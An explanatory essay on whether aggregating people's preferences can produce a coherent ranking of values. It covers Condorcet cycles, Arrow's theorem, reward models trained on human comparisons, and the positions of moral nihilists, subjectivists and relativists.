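# Whether aggregated human preferences can yield a coherent ordering of values

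## What an ordering of values is and what it means to aggregate preferences

Preference aggregation means combining several people's rankings into one collective ranking or choice. Voters do it with candidates, committees with proposals, and economists with policies when they ask which would be best for a society as a whole. Social choice theory, the field that studies the methods, goes back to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting rules. When people disagree about what matters and how much, can any method combine their rankings into one that does not contradict itself?

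Three people and three options are enough to show why this is hard. Condorcet discovered the problem and published it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents it with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

The three people vote on the options two at a time. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. Persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one, although a consistent ranking would put A above C. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle.

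The letters can stand for almost anything. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of disarmament, cold war and hot war. They could also stand for liberty, equality and security, with three citizens ranking them by importance.

Majority voting is a reasonable method to start from. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, lets any single voter break a tie, and never counts a vote against the option it supports (Miller, 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*). Problems arise when there are three or more options.

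### Preferences, values and evaluative claims

A preference is a person's comparison of options, such as Ana's preference for X over Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2024) defends a stricter definition for economics, on which a preference must also be total, meaning that it takes into account everything the person judges relevant. A value is a standard by which someone ranks options, such as liberty, equality or the relief of suffering. An evaluative claim is a claim that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or better or worse than something else.

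Preferring X is different from claiming that X is better. Ana and Ben don't contradict each other if she prefers tea and he prefers coffee, but they at least seem to if she asserts that equality matters more than liberty and he asserts the reverse. A person can also prefer what they judge to be worse. For example, a father may judge that a lottery for places at a good school would be better, and still prefer the arrangement that favours his daughter. So even a perfect method for combining preferences would only give a ranking of what the group wants. Treating that as a ranking of what is better requires a further premise, such as that the good of a society consists in its members getting what they prefer.

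Arrow wrote that if the social ranking of two states of society never changed with people's values, there would have to be an objective social good independent of what individuals desire. He contrasted the older view that such a good exists with the view of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarians, who built the social good out of the good of individuals. Arrow mainly wanted to aggregate people's values, which he distinguished from their tastes. A person's tastes rank states of society by what the person would consume in each, while values add general standards such as equity.

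The line between the two is blurry, and someone must still decide which preferences count. Most people feel that preferences about matters that are none of one's business should not count. But Arrow pointed out that nothing in the formal theory distinguishes a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. Counting one and ignoring the other is itself a value judgment, which must be made before any aggregation.

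Ranking evaluative claims is also ambiguous. Ranking one claim above another can mean that it is truer or better supported. Most people, for example, are more confident that torturing someone for fun is wrong than that eating eggs is. A ranking can also mean that one value outweighs another when they conflict, as when a judge puts a defendant's right to a fair trial above the public's interest in a quick one. Confidence and weight vary independently. Someone may be quite certain that punctuality matters and unsure whether insect suffering does, yet think that insect suffering, if it matters, matters far more.

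The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists belief orderings over hypotheses and conflicting value rankings as separate things one might try to combine. When the beliefs concern a matter of fact, that fact provides a standard for judging the result that doesn't depend on the procedure. Condorcet showed that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. A ranking of values by weight has such an independent standard only if there is a fact about which values outweigh which, and philosophers disagree about whether there is.

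### Orderings, profiles and aggregation rules

An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that any two options are ranked or tied. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Social choice theorists write *xRy* for "*x* is at least as good as *y*", which gives:

- Completeness: for all *x* and *y*, *xRy* or *yRx*.
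- Transitivity: for all *x*, *y* and *z*, if *xRy* and *yRz*, then *xRz*.

*x* is strictly better than *y* if *xRy* holds and *yRx* does not, and the two are tied if both hold. The majority ranking in the three-person case is complete, since every pair has a winner, but it is not transitive.

A partial ordering is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. These gaps can be harmless. Someone who knows which of five dishes she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. More information or reflection can resolve some gaps, but others may never be resolved, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, from its entry on preferences, of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

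The most cautious way to combine a group's rankings produces a partial ordering. It ranks X above Y only when every member does. The result is always transitive, but it often ranks very few pairs. In the three-person case it ranks none, because there is no pair on which all three agree.

A profile is the list of everyone's individual rankings, so the table of three rankings above is one profile. Counting ties, three options can be ordered in 13 ways, so three people can produce 13³, or 2,197, different profiles. An aggregation rule turns each profile into a collective ranking or choice. In Arrow's formulation, the group looks for a rule before it knows which profile will occur.

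A rule that never produces a cycle is easy to write. It could copy person 1's ranking and ignore everyone else's, or list the options alphabetically regardless of anyone's preferences. The harder question is whether an acceptable rule can always produce an ordering. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can do so while meeting a short list of conditions that seem modest.

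All of this uses ordinal preference, which records only the order of options. Cardinal preference also records how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Economists once took it for granted that these strengths were quantities of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure them. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then devised ways to measure strength of preference without relying on pleasure.

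Numbers can break the cycle. Take some invented scores out of ten, which keep each person's order exactly as it was:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 16 |

The totals form an ordering, with B first, C second and A last. But the sum treats person 1's ten as equal to person 3's ten. This is an interpersonal comparison, which compares one person's strength of preference or level of welfare with another's. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning.

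### What a cycle costs

A cycle leaves the group with no best option. If it picks A, a majority would rather have C. If it picks C, a majority would rather have B, and if it picks B, a majority would rather have A. There is no Condorcet winner, that is, no option that a majority prefers to each of the others taken one at a time.

Committees and parliaments have to decide anyway, and they often do it by a series of pairwise votes. Miller uses the word "agenda" for the specified order of the votes. In the three-person case there are three possible agendas, and they lead to three different results:

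| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Whichever option enters last wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can pick the outcome by choosing the order, as long as everyone votes sincerely. The members' preferences are identical in all three rows, so they cannot explain why the group chose C rather than A. Arrow saw this pattern in how then-recent US Congresses had handled federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to public and parochial schools.

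It is not obvious that a group ought to be consistent in the way a person is. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to collective choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem, Arrow later answered that if the collective ranking is transitive, the result does not depend on the agenda, or the path the group takes to reach it.

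In 1973, Charles Plott imagined a group that divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again among the winners. He called a procedure path independent if the final choice is the same however the group divides the options. A complete collective ranking with transitive strict preferences is enough for path independence, even if ties are not transitive. For example, A may tie with B, and B with C, while A is strictly better than C. The danger of manipulated agendas is therefore a good argument against cycles but a weaker argument for requiring a full ordering.

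Cyclic preferences can also cost a single person money. Philosophers use the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps, a dealer can return her to the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying no matter how much she has already lost.

### Reward models as aggregation

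A reward model learns from human comparisons to give each response of an AI system a single score. Developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit the scores to the answers, usually with a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the AI system towards responses with high scores. The people who compare the responses may disagree, as the textbook chapter *Aggregation* points out, but one set of scores has to serve for all of them, so the developers have applied an aggregation rule, knowingly or not. If majorities of the annotators preferred response A to B, B to C, and C to A, any set of scores would have to contradict at least one of those majorities, because numerical scores cannot form a cycle. Different rules can also pick different winners from the same rankings, so *Aggregation* treats the choice of rule as a value judgment. An annotator's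 answer is also only evidence of a preference, and late in a long session it may reflect tiredness more than preference.

### The main positions

Nihilists hold that no evaluative claim is true, and therefore that no value ranks above another. Subjectivists and relativists accept rankings of values, but only relative to a person or culture. The political scientist William Riker and his followers take Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Utilitarians think that strengths of preference, or levels of welfare, can be compared between people and added up to give an ordering. Pluralists believe that some values rank above others but that some pairs have no ranking. Deliberative theorists want people to discuss and revise their preferences before anyone combines them. Proceduralists seek agreement on a fair way to decide, without requiring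 a shared ranking of values.

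## Nihilists: no evaluative claim is true, so none ranks above another

When Ana says that equality matters more than liberty, nihilists think she is trying to state a fact, but that no such fact exists. In *Error theory*, the philosopher Richard Joyce compares this view with that of atheists, who think that believers mean their claims about God literally but that no God exists to make them true. He notes in *Nihilism* that "moral nihilism" is most often a synonym for error theory. Error theorists disagree with relativists, who take Ana's claim to be about some person's or culture's standards, and with expressivists, who think she is voicing an attitude.

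The best-known case for error theory comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977), which opens with the thesis that there are no objective values. Mackie used "values" broadly to include rightness, duty and beauty as well as goodness.

### The argument from disagreement

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mackie’s “Moral Skepticism”* (2019), a lecture handout, gives the argument in three steps:

1. There is a great deal of moral disagreement.
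2. The best explanation of it is that there are no objective moral facts.
3. So there is good reason to believe that there are no objective moral facts.

Mackie did not think that disagreement alone supported any ethical view. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes him calling the variation in moral codes "a fact of anthropology" from which no such view follows. His argument depends on the second premise, which concerns why people disagree. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie put that down to speculation on inadequate evidence. He thought moral disagreement came from people's different ways of life. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* describes the rival explanation, that moral facts exist and some cultures have worse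 access to them than others. Mackie found that less believable.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, replied that disagreement is suspicious only in some subjects. If millions of people claimed to have seen unicorns but disagreed widely about their size and shape, we would discount the reports, because real unicorns would have led to more consistent ones. Nobody supposes that moral facts cause beliefs in that way. Philosophers disagree even more than moralists do, and it doesn't follow that every philosophical thesis, including Mackie's, is false. Many moral errors also have ordinary explanations. Defenders of slavery may have held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, or depended on slavery for their income.

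The nihilist can answer that such explanations work equally well for people we think are right. If a slave owner's income explains his opinion, an abolitionist's upbringing may explain hers, and neither explanation involves a moral fact. Dworkin accepted that we sometimes cannot explain why others went wrong, except by saying they did not "see" what we see. He thought this called for modesty, but that we still have all our moral reasons for condemning slavery.

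The argument from disagreement is incomplete. At most it shows that we can explain people's moral opinions without moral facts, and a fact can exist without explaining anyone's opinion. The nihilist needs a further reason to reject belief in moral facts.

### The argument from queerness

Mackie's second argument tries to supply that reason. Harvard University's *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) states it like this:

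1. If moral values existed, they would have to be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So moral values do not exist.

Nihilists model their argument on the one against phlogiston, a substance early chemists believed in. Phlogiston would have to be stored in everything flammable and released when it burns. Nothing fits that description, so phlogiston does not exist.

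Mackie said that an objectively prescriptive thing would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. His model was Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who came to know it would be moved to pursue it, whatever they had wanted before. Mackie thought that such a thing would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it. He also asked how values could be connected to ordinary facts. People say that an act is wrong because it causes pain, but the wrongness doesn't follow from the pain by logic or by the meanings of the words.

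Dworkin complained that "to-be-pursuedness" was a metaphor nobody had explained. If it means that good ends pull on everyone who contemplates them, ordinary morality doesn't imply this, since people plainly feel different pulls. If it means that a moral duty always supplies a moral reason, that follows from the meanings of "duty" and "reason" and isn't queer.

Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) has a version that avoids the first half of this complaint, because it drops the talk of pulls and motives:

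1. If there are moral facts, some facts count in favour of acting in certain ways, whatever the agent wants and whatever rules the agent has adopted.
2. This relation of counting in favour cannot be reduced to anything non-normative.
3. Irreducible relations of that kind are too strange to believe in.
4. So we should not believe in moral facts.

As for the second half, a link in meaning between "duty" and "reason" doesn't show that either exists, just as the link between "phlogiston" and "released in combustion" didn't show that phlogiston existed. But the third premise is little more than a judgment that reasons are strange, and someone who finds them familiar won't accept it.

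Bart Streumer (2017), in *Unbelievable Errors*, defends an error theory about all normative judgments, including judgments about what there is reason to believe. His argument relies less on a sense of strangeness:

1. Normative judgments are beliefs that ascribe normative properties.
2. Such a property would have to be either irreducibly normative or identical to a descriptive property, such as causing pain.
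3. No property is irreducibly normative. For any normative predicate there is a descriptive one, however long, that necessarily applies to exactly the same things, and predicates that necessarily apply to the same things ascribe the same property.
4. No normative property is identical to a descriptive one.
5. So there are no normative properties, and all normative judgments are false.

Critics can dispute the third premise with an example from geometry. "Has three sides" and "has three angles" necessarily apply to the same polygons, yet they seem to ascribe different properties.

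Philosophers disagree about whether Mackie himself was a nihilist. Selim Berker argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that he was not a nihilist of any kind, and Mackie defends moral claims in the later chapters of *Ethics*. Philosophers have discussed the arguments independently of his own view.

### An empty ranking is not a universal tie

According to nihilists, liberty and equality are not equally good, even though neither is better than the other. "Equally good" ascribes goodness just as "better" does, and nihilists hold that nothing has any goodness. They therefore have to reject completeness, the condition that any two options are ranked or tied. Without it, we can't infer that two options are equally good from the fact that neither is better.

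For the nihilist *xRy* ("*x* is at least as good as *y*") is never true, which rules out ties as well as strict rankings. Even *xRx* fails, because liberty is not as good as itself if it isn't good to any degree. With three options there are nine pairs to consider, counting order and counting each option paired with itself:

| | Universal tie | Empty ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which *xRy* holds | All nine | None |
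| Complete? | Yes | No |
| Transitive? | Yes | Yes, but only because no case arises that could break it |
| An ordering? | Yes | No |

Having no value is different from having a value of zero, which is a position on a scale, so nihilism does not imply that all things are equal in value. Two glasses of water at zero degrees are equally cold because both have a temperature. The numbers seven and nine have no temperature, so neither is colder than the other, and they are not equally cold.

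The argument from queerness also counts against ties. If two options were objectively equal in value, everyone would be required to be indifferent between them, whatever they wanted, and that requirement would be as strange as an objective requirement to prefer one of them.

According to Harvard University's handout, for a nihilist there is no such thing as permissibility, so nothing is permitted and nothing is forbidden. It is therefore also a mistake to suppose, as people often do, that if nihilism is true, everything is permitted.

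The empty ranking also differs from the gaps that a cautious aggregation rule leaves. Agreement among the three people would fill the gaps under the unanimity rule, but it would add nothing to the nihilist's ranking. The empty ranking is also different from the incommensurability that pluralists believe in, because that holds between options that have value.

### Can nihilists state their view consistently?

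"All moral claims are false" runs into trouble with negation. Charles Pigden calls the trouble the doppelganger problem in *Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem*, and a blog post about his paper, *The Absence of Moral Properties* (2016), lays out the steps. With theft as the example, they are:

1. All moral claims are false.
2. So "theft is wrong" is false.
3. So "it is not the case that theft is wrong" is true.
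4. But that is a moral claim too.
5. So at least one moral claim is true, which contradicts the first step.

The simplest repair is to narrow the thesis. *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* (Kalf 2018) presents Mackie's theory as one about affirmative moral judgments, such as the judgment that giving to the poor is obligatory. A nihilist can say that the untrue claims are those that simply ascribe a value to something or rank two things as better, worse or equal. Denials of such claims can then be true without contradiction.

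A second repair uses P. F. Strawson's view that "the present king of France is bald" is neither true nor false, because there is no such king. If "theft is wrong" is neither true nor false for a similar reason, the second step fails. The ranking is still empty, since a claim with no truth value isn't true.

"Theft is not wrong" seems to mean that theft is allowed. Olson answers that it suggests this in conversation without entailing it. We normally assume that some set of rules applies, and that those rules allow whatever they don't forbid. Where no rules apply, the suggestion disappears. Chess has no offside rule, for example, so a chess move is neither offside nor onside. Stephen Harrop, however, argues in the student journal *Aporia* that Mackie's view implies a contradiction and that the available ways of translating the negation do not remove it.

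The repair works well for comparisons. The inference from "A is not better than B" to "B is at least as good as A" again relies on completeness, so without it the nihilist can deny that A is better and say nothing in B's favour.

### Is the denial itself an evaluative claim?

Dworkin's main charge is that a consistent thesis may still be a value judgment. A critic who says there is no answer to whether Picasso or Braque was the greater artist has made a claim about art and must give artistic reasons for it. By the same reasoning, "no value is better than another" is an evaluative claim and needs evaluative reasons to support it.

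Dworkin describes an argument about abortion after the diagnosis of a serious fetal abnormality. One person says abortion is forbidden, a second that it is mandatory, and a third that it is permissible but not mandatory. A fourth says they are all mistaken, because there are no moral properties. Dworkin thinks the fourth person is no more neutral than the third, because both imply that it is a mistake to demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds.

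But the third person also thinks it would be wrong to interfere with the decision, and the fourth does not. Similarly, "no value is better than another" is certainly an evaluative claim when it comes from someone who believes that all values are equal, but when it comes from a nihilist, it is more like someone who doesn't believe in witches saying "no witch is more powerful than another".

The charge is more damaging to people who want to keep their morality and deny only its objectivity. They say that genocide is wrong, but not "really" wrong. Dworkin argues that "really wrong" just means wrong whatever anyone thinks, so denying it takes back part of the original judgment. He recognised that Mackie did not claim to leave ordinary moral judgments untouched, and read him as holding, on non-moral grounds, that ordinary morality is false.

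Dworkin argues against nihilism on the ground that it implies there is no moral objection to exterminating an ethnic group or torturing a child for fun. He thinks no philosophical premise could be certain enough to make him accept that implication. He finds it far harder to believe than the claim that people have a special, fallible capacity for moral judgment that we can't explain.

Nihilists can say that part of the shock comes from taking "no moral objection" to mean permission. Streumer goes further and agrees that nobody can believe his theory. To believe it, a person would have to understand that it implies there is no reason to believe anything, including the theory itself, and he thinks nobody can believe something while believing there is no reason to. Streumer counts this in the theory's favour, because if we could not believe it even if it were true, our failure to believe it is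 poor evidence that it is false.

This is ingenious, but a false theory could be unbelievable for the same reason. Robert Koons (2018), reviewing *Unbelievable Errors*, agreed that its main thesis was beyond belief and looked for the book's value in its paradox. Bruno's *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* answers more directly. It grants that nobody can believe the theory, but argues from premises people can believe that the arguments for it cannot all be sound. Dworkin's comparison therefore still has force, because a nihilist needs premises more credible than the claim that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and metaphysics has few such premises.

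### Better and worse evidence

Mackie knew that his argument from queerness might rule out more than values. If strangeness is a reason to reject values, perhaps we should also reject number, causation, necessity and infinite space. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout lists these among the "companions in guilt", meaning other things that the same reasoning would rule out. Mackie replied that we can account for most of them on the basis of experience, and that we should reject any we cannot account for, as we should values.

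Terence Cuneo chose a more awkward companion in *The Normative Web* (2007). Some beliefs are better supported than others, and people ought to give up beliefs that the evidence refutes. These facts about evidence and belief seem as prescriptive as moral facts. They apply to people whatever they want, since a man who would love to believe that he is healthy still has reason to believe his test results. The core of Cuneo's argument is:

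1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what anyone has reason to believe.
2. There are facts about what people have reason to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

If the first premise is right, nihilists have a problem, because their own arguments contain normative claims. In MIT's versions, the conclusion of the argument from disagreement is that there is "good reason to believe" something, and the argument from queerness has a premise about what we "should avoid" positing.

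The nihilist could reject the first premise. "Better evidence" might just mean evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable, and a claim about probability need not imply anything about what people ought to believe. The nihilist could then accept that a fingerprint is better evidence than a rumour, but deny that anyone ought, regardless of their aims, to believe what the evidence supports.

Streumer and Olson reject the second premise instead. They accept that there are no irreducible reasons for belief but point out that an argument can be sound without them, because soundness requires only true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Harvard's version of the argument from queerness meets this standard if its premises are true, since none of them is about what anyone should believe.

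The second reply is consistent but hard to accept. If it is right, nobody has any reason to accept nihilism, and a person who ignores every argument for it makes no mistake in reasoning. The first reply is easier to accept, but the nihilist then has to explain why "you ought to believe your test results" looks so much like a fact.

### What nihilism leaves standing

People would still have preferences if nihilism were true. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought it would make no difference if a world lost its objective values while its people went on caring about the same things. Mackie disagreed. He held that objective values would back up some of people's concerns, and that people could acquire those concerns by finding something out. Without such values, a person who comes to care about something new has only developed a new feeling.

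A nihilist can also accept rankings made by an agreed standard. Mackie allowed that judges can grade apples or sheepdogs correctly by agreed criteria, and a nihilist can likewise accept that A comes first by the Borda count, which scores each option by how many rivals each person places below it. But the nihilist cannot accept that people ought to use these criteria, that one aggregation rule is fairer than another, or that a group ought to abide by the result. A group can still adopt a rule and follow it simply because it wants a decision.

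Agreement would not change this. Mackie pointed out that values everyone shares would be intersubjective, which is not the same as objective. Suppose the three people in the opening example all ranked liberty first, equality second and security third. Majority voting would then produce an ordering instead of a cycle. A nihilist would accept that ordering as an accurate record of what the three people want, but would still deny that liberty is better than security.

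## Subjectivists and relativists: values are ranked only from a standpoint

Subjectivists and relativists agree with nihilists that no value ranks above another independently of every person and culture. But they think "equality matters more than liberty" can still be true relative to a standpoint, such as one person's preferences or her society's moral code. Subjectivists and relativists disagree with each other about whose standpoint counts. Expressivists also trace values to people's attitudes, and readers often confuse them with subjectivists, but expressivists don't think value claims describe attitudes.

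### Reports of one's own attitude

For simple subjectivists, an evaluative claim reports the speaker's attitude. When Ana says that equality matters more than liberty, she is saying that she ranks equality higher. This view needs none of the strange properties Mackie objected to, since nobody doubts that people have preferences. It also explains why Ana's own reaction seems to entitle her to the claim. John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) points out that people who have tried a food call it "tasty" if they like its flavour and "not tasty" if they don't, which would be a very poor way to judge tastiness if it were as objective as acidity.

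If Ana reports her ranking and Ben reports his, both speak truly and they no longer contradict each other. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane calls this the problem of lost disagreement. If one person says that licorice is tasty, another can reply "No, it's not", but it would be odd to answer "I like this" with "No, I don't like it". MacFarlane accepts the subjectivist's reply that people with opposed preferences still have something to argue about, but this doesn't explain why Ben would call Ana's claim false.

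Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) raises an objection to simple subjectivism based on changes of mind. On Monday someone believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also believes that she prefers Matisse. She then looks at more paintings, and by Wednesday she no longer thinks Matisse is better. She will say that her belief about the painters was false but her belief about her preference was true, because she did prefer Matisse on Monday. The simple subjectivist has to say that both beliefs were true, since both were about the same preference.

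### A group's agreement

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that judgments that someone ought to do something, or was wrong to do it, make sense only in relation to an agreement among the members of a group. In such an agreement, the members intend to act in certain ways, on the understanding that the others will too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or rejects it only out of ignorance. This makes it easier to see how morality can motivate people.

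Harman argued that his theory explains why most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. Everyone is vulnerable to harm, so rich and poor alike gain from an agreement not to harm each other. The rich and strong have much less to gain from an agreement to help everyone in need. Bargaining between people of unequal power would therefore lead to a strict duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

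Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguishes the claim that different people can be subject to different ultimate demands from claims about the meaning and truth of moral judgments. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) adds the condition that the difference must not result from applying a deeper, shared demand to different circumstances. British drivers must keep left and French drivers must keep right, but this difference doesn't qualify because both groups are subject to the same demand to drive safely.

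Harman describes a hired killer whose gang brought him up to despise outsiders. Harman thought it a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill, although outsiders can still call him evil. Lomasky (1979), in *Harman’s Moral Relativism*, argues that we can explain why such "ought" judgments sound odd without appealing to agreements. Telling the killer what he ought to do may sound odd only because it is pointless.

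Reformers are a harder case. If "wrong" meant "contrary to my society's agreement", an abolitionist in a society that had agreed to slavery would be mistaken in calling slavery wrong. Harman can answer that she may be appealing to other parts of the agreement that conflict with slavery, such as a general ban on cruelty, but then her case depends on what her society already accepts.

### Truth relative to the person assessing

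Kölbel wants to keep the contradiction between Ana and Ben without saying that either is at fault. He defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. There is a short argument that this is impossible:

1. Either equality matters more than liberty or it does not.
2. If it does, then Ben, who denies it, believes something untrue.
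3. If it does not, Ana believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

Kölbel replaces the fourth step with the principle that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue from one's own perspective, where a perspective settles which claims are true. Ana and Ben disagree about the same claim, but it is true from her perspective and false from his, so neither has made a mistake.

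MacFarlane holds that a claim should be judged by the standard of whoever is assessing it, even if someone else made it. In *Relativism* (2011), he imagines that he called fish sticks tasty when he was ten and now finds them disgusting. If his tastes at ten were the standard, he could let the old claim stand, but he thinks he has to take it back.

He also advises against the phrase "faultless disagreement". Nobody can coherently say "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true", and from any single standpoint at least one of Ana and Ben is wrong. They are faultless only in the sense that each believes what is true by their own standard.

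This works well for licorice, but less clearly for equality. MacFarlane leaves open whether all evaluative words behave like "tasty", and Kölbel takes most of his examples from matters of taste because the intuition is strongest there. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never makes it rational for either side to change their mind. Learning that other people dislike licorice gives someone no reason to reconsider, but a person who learns that thoughtful people rank liberty above equality usually thinks it worth asking why, which suggests she thinks her own ranking could be wrong.

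The feeling that neither side is at fault is weak evidence for relativism. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realists, who believe in moral facts that hold from every standpoint, can also explain this feeling if it is about how people came to their beliefs. Ana and Ben may both have reasoned well from what they knew. According to *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, philosophers have used the same appearances to argue both for and against relativism.

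### Expressing an attitude without reporting it

Expressivists think that Ana is voicing her ranking, not describing it. MacFarlane compares this to smiling and licking your lips after biting into an apple, rather than saying you like it. A. J. Ayer concluded that people cannot really dispute about values. To avoid that conclusion, Simon Blackburn tried to show in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that attitudes can conflict, and follow from one another, much as beliefs do. He needed this to explain reasoning such as "if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong", which a person can accept without disapproving of lying.

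Kölbel argues that if Blackburn succeeds, there can be no faultless disagreement, because the argument against it works even without the word "true". Blackburn can accept that because he isn't a relativist. He illustrates the difference by imagining a world where everyone approves of kicking dogs. A simple subjectivist has to say that people in that world would speak truly if they said it was fine. Blackburn thinks that when we judge the imagined world, we express the attitudes we actually have, and we disapprove of kicking dogs there too.

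The views differ about what Ben can say when Ana claims that equality matters more:

| View | What Ana is doing | Can Ben, who ranks liberty higher, say she spoke truly? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Reporting her own ranking | Yes |
| Relativism to the speaker's group | Saying what her group's standard ranks higher | Yes, if she is right about her group |
| Relativism to the assessor | Making a claim that each assessor judges by their own standard | No |
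| Expressivism | Expressing her ranking | No, because he would be expressing it too |

### Does it follow that no claim is better than another?

Many people think that relativism treats all values as equal. Brown reports in *Cultural Relativism 2.0* that, after the attacks of September 2001, the conservative critic William Bennett warned that relativism leaves no basis for declaring some cultures better than others. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict saw this equality more favourably, describing cultures as "equally valid patterns of life" (quoted in Steven Lukes, *Relativism*).

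Neither conclusion follows. Paris is nearer than Rome if you are in London, but Rome is nearer if you are in Milan. Neither is nearer regardless of where you are, but that doesn't make them equally near. They are equally near only from places the same distance from both.

In the same way, equality ranks above liberty from Ana's standpoint and below it from Ben's. The two values tie only from the standpoint of someone who is indifferent between them. "All standpoints are equally good" is also an evaluative claim, so a relativist must say that it too is true only from a standpoint, and it is probably false from Ana's. The argument that all standpoints are equally good needs a further premise, that they tie from a standpoint outside them all, and relativists deny that such a standpoint exists.

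A critic could say that "no claim is better" means only that no ranking holds independently of any standpoint. If relativism is true, that is correct, but it means that values are unranked outside any standpoint rather than tied. It also gives Ana no reason to stop ranking equality first.

Still, this defence is somewhat hollow, since Ben's standard favours his ranking just as automatically. MacFarlane illustrates the problem with an epicure who wants to believe that good taste is an achievement. She can't regard anyone else's taste as more accurate than her own, because she judges accuracy by her own taste. But she can think someone else's taste better in other ways. For example, people with refined tastes may get more pleasure from food, and she can want to become like them.

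### Hume's better judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume agreed that beauty belongs to the observer's feelings, not to the object, but he rejected the inference that all feelings about beauty are equally right. He argued that anyone who considered the minor poet John Ogilby equal to John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

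Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume concluded that some people perceive more than others, even where beauty is a matter of feeling. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have strong sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

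That joint verdict aggregates preferences, but it doesn't rank everything. Hume thought good judges can differ blamelessly because of their age, temperament or country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. So Hume's method gives a partial ordering that puts Milton above Ogilby but leaves Ovid and Horace unranked against each other.

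Relativists can accept most of Hume's argument. In his story about the wine tasters, the key found in the barrel proved that there was leather and iron in the wine, but it didn't prove that they made the wine worse. Hume said that everyone values the qualities of his good judges. If so, his standard holds relative to a standpoint that everyone shares. People who cared more about loyalty to their own poets than about freedom from prejudice would choose other judges.

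### Relativism and tolerance

Relativists have often wanted to conclude that societies should leave each other alone. Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, called a popular form of this "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". It consists of three propositions:

1. "Right" means "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" has a functionalist sense, which concerns what keeps the society going.
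3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third proposition is supposed to hold for every society, so it uses "wrong" in a sense that the first rules out. If we make it relative too, it means only that interference is wrong for societies whose values forbid it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) points out that societies also differ in their attitudes to other moral outlooks. A society that believed it had a duty to convert its neighbours would be right, by its own standards, to interfere.

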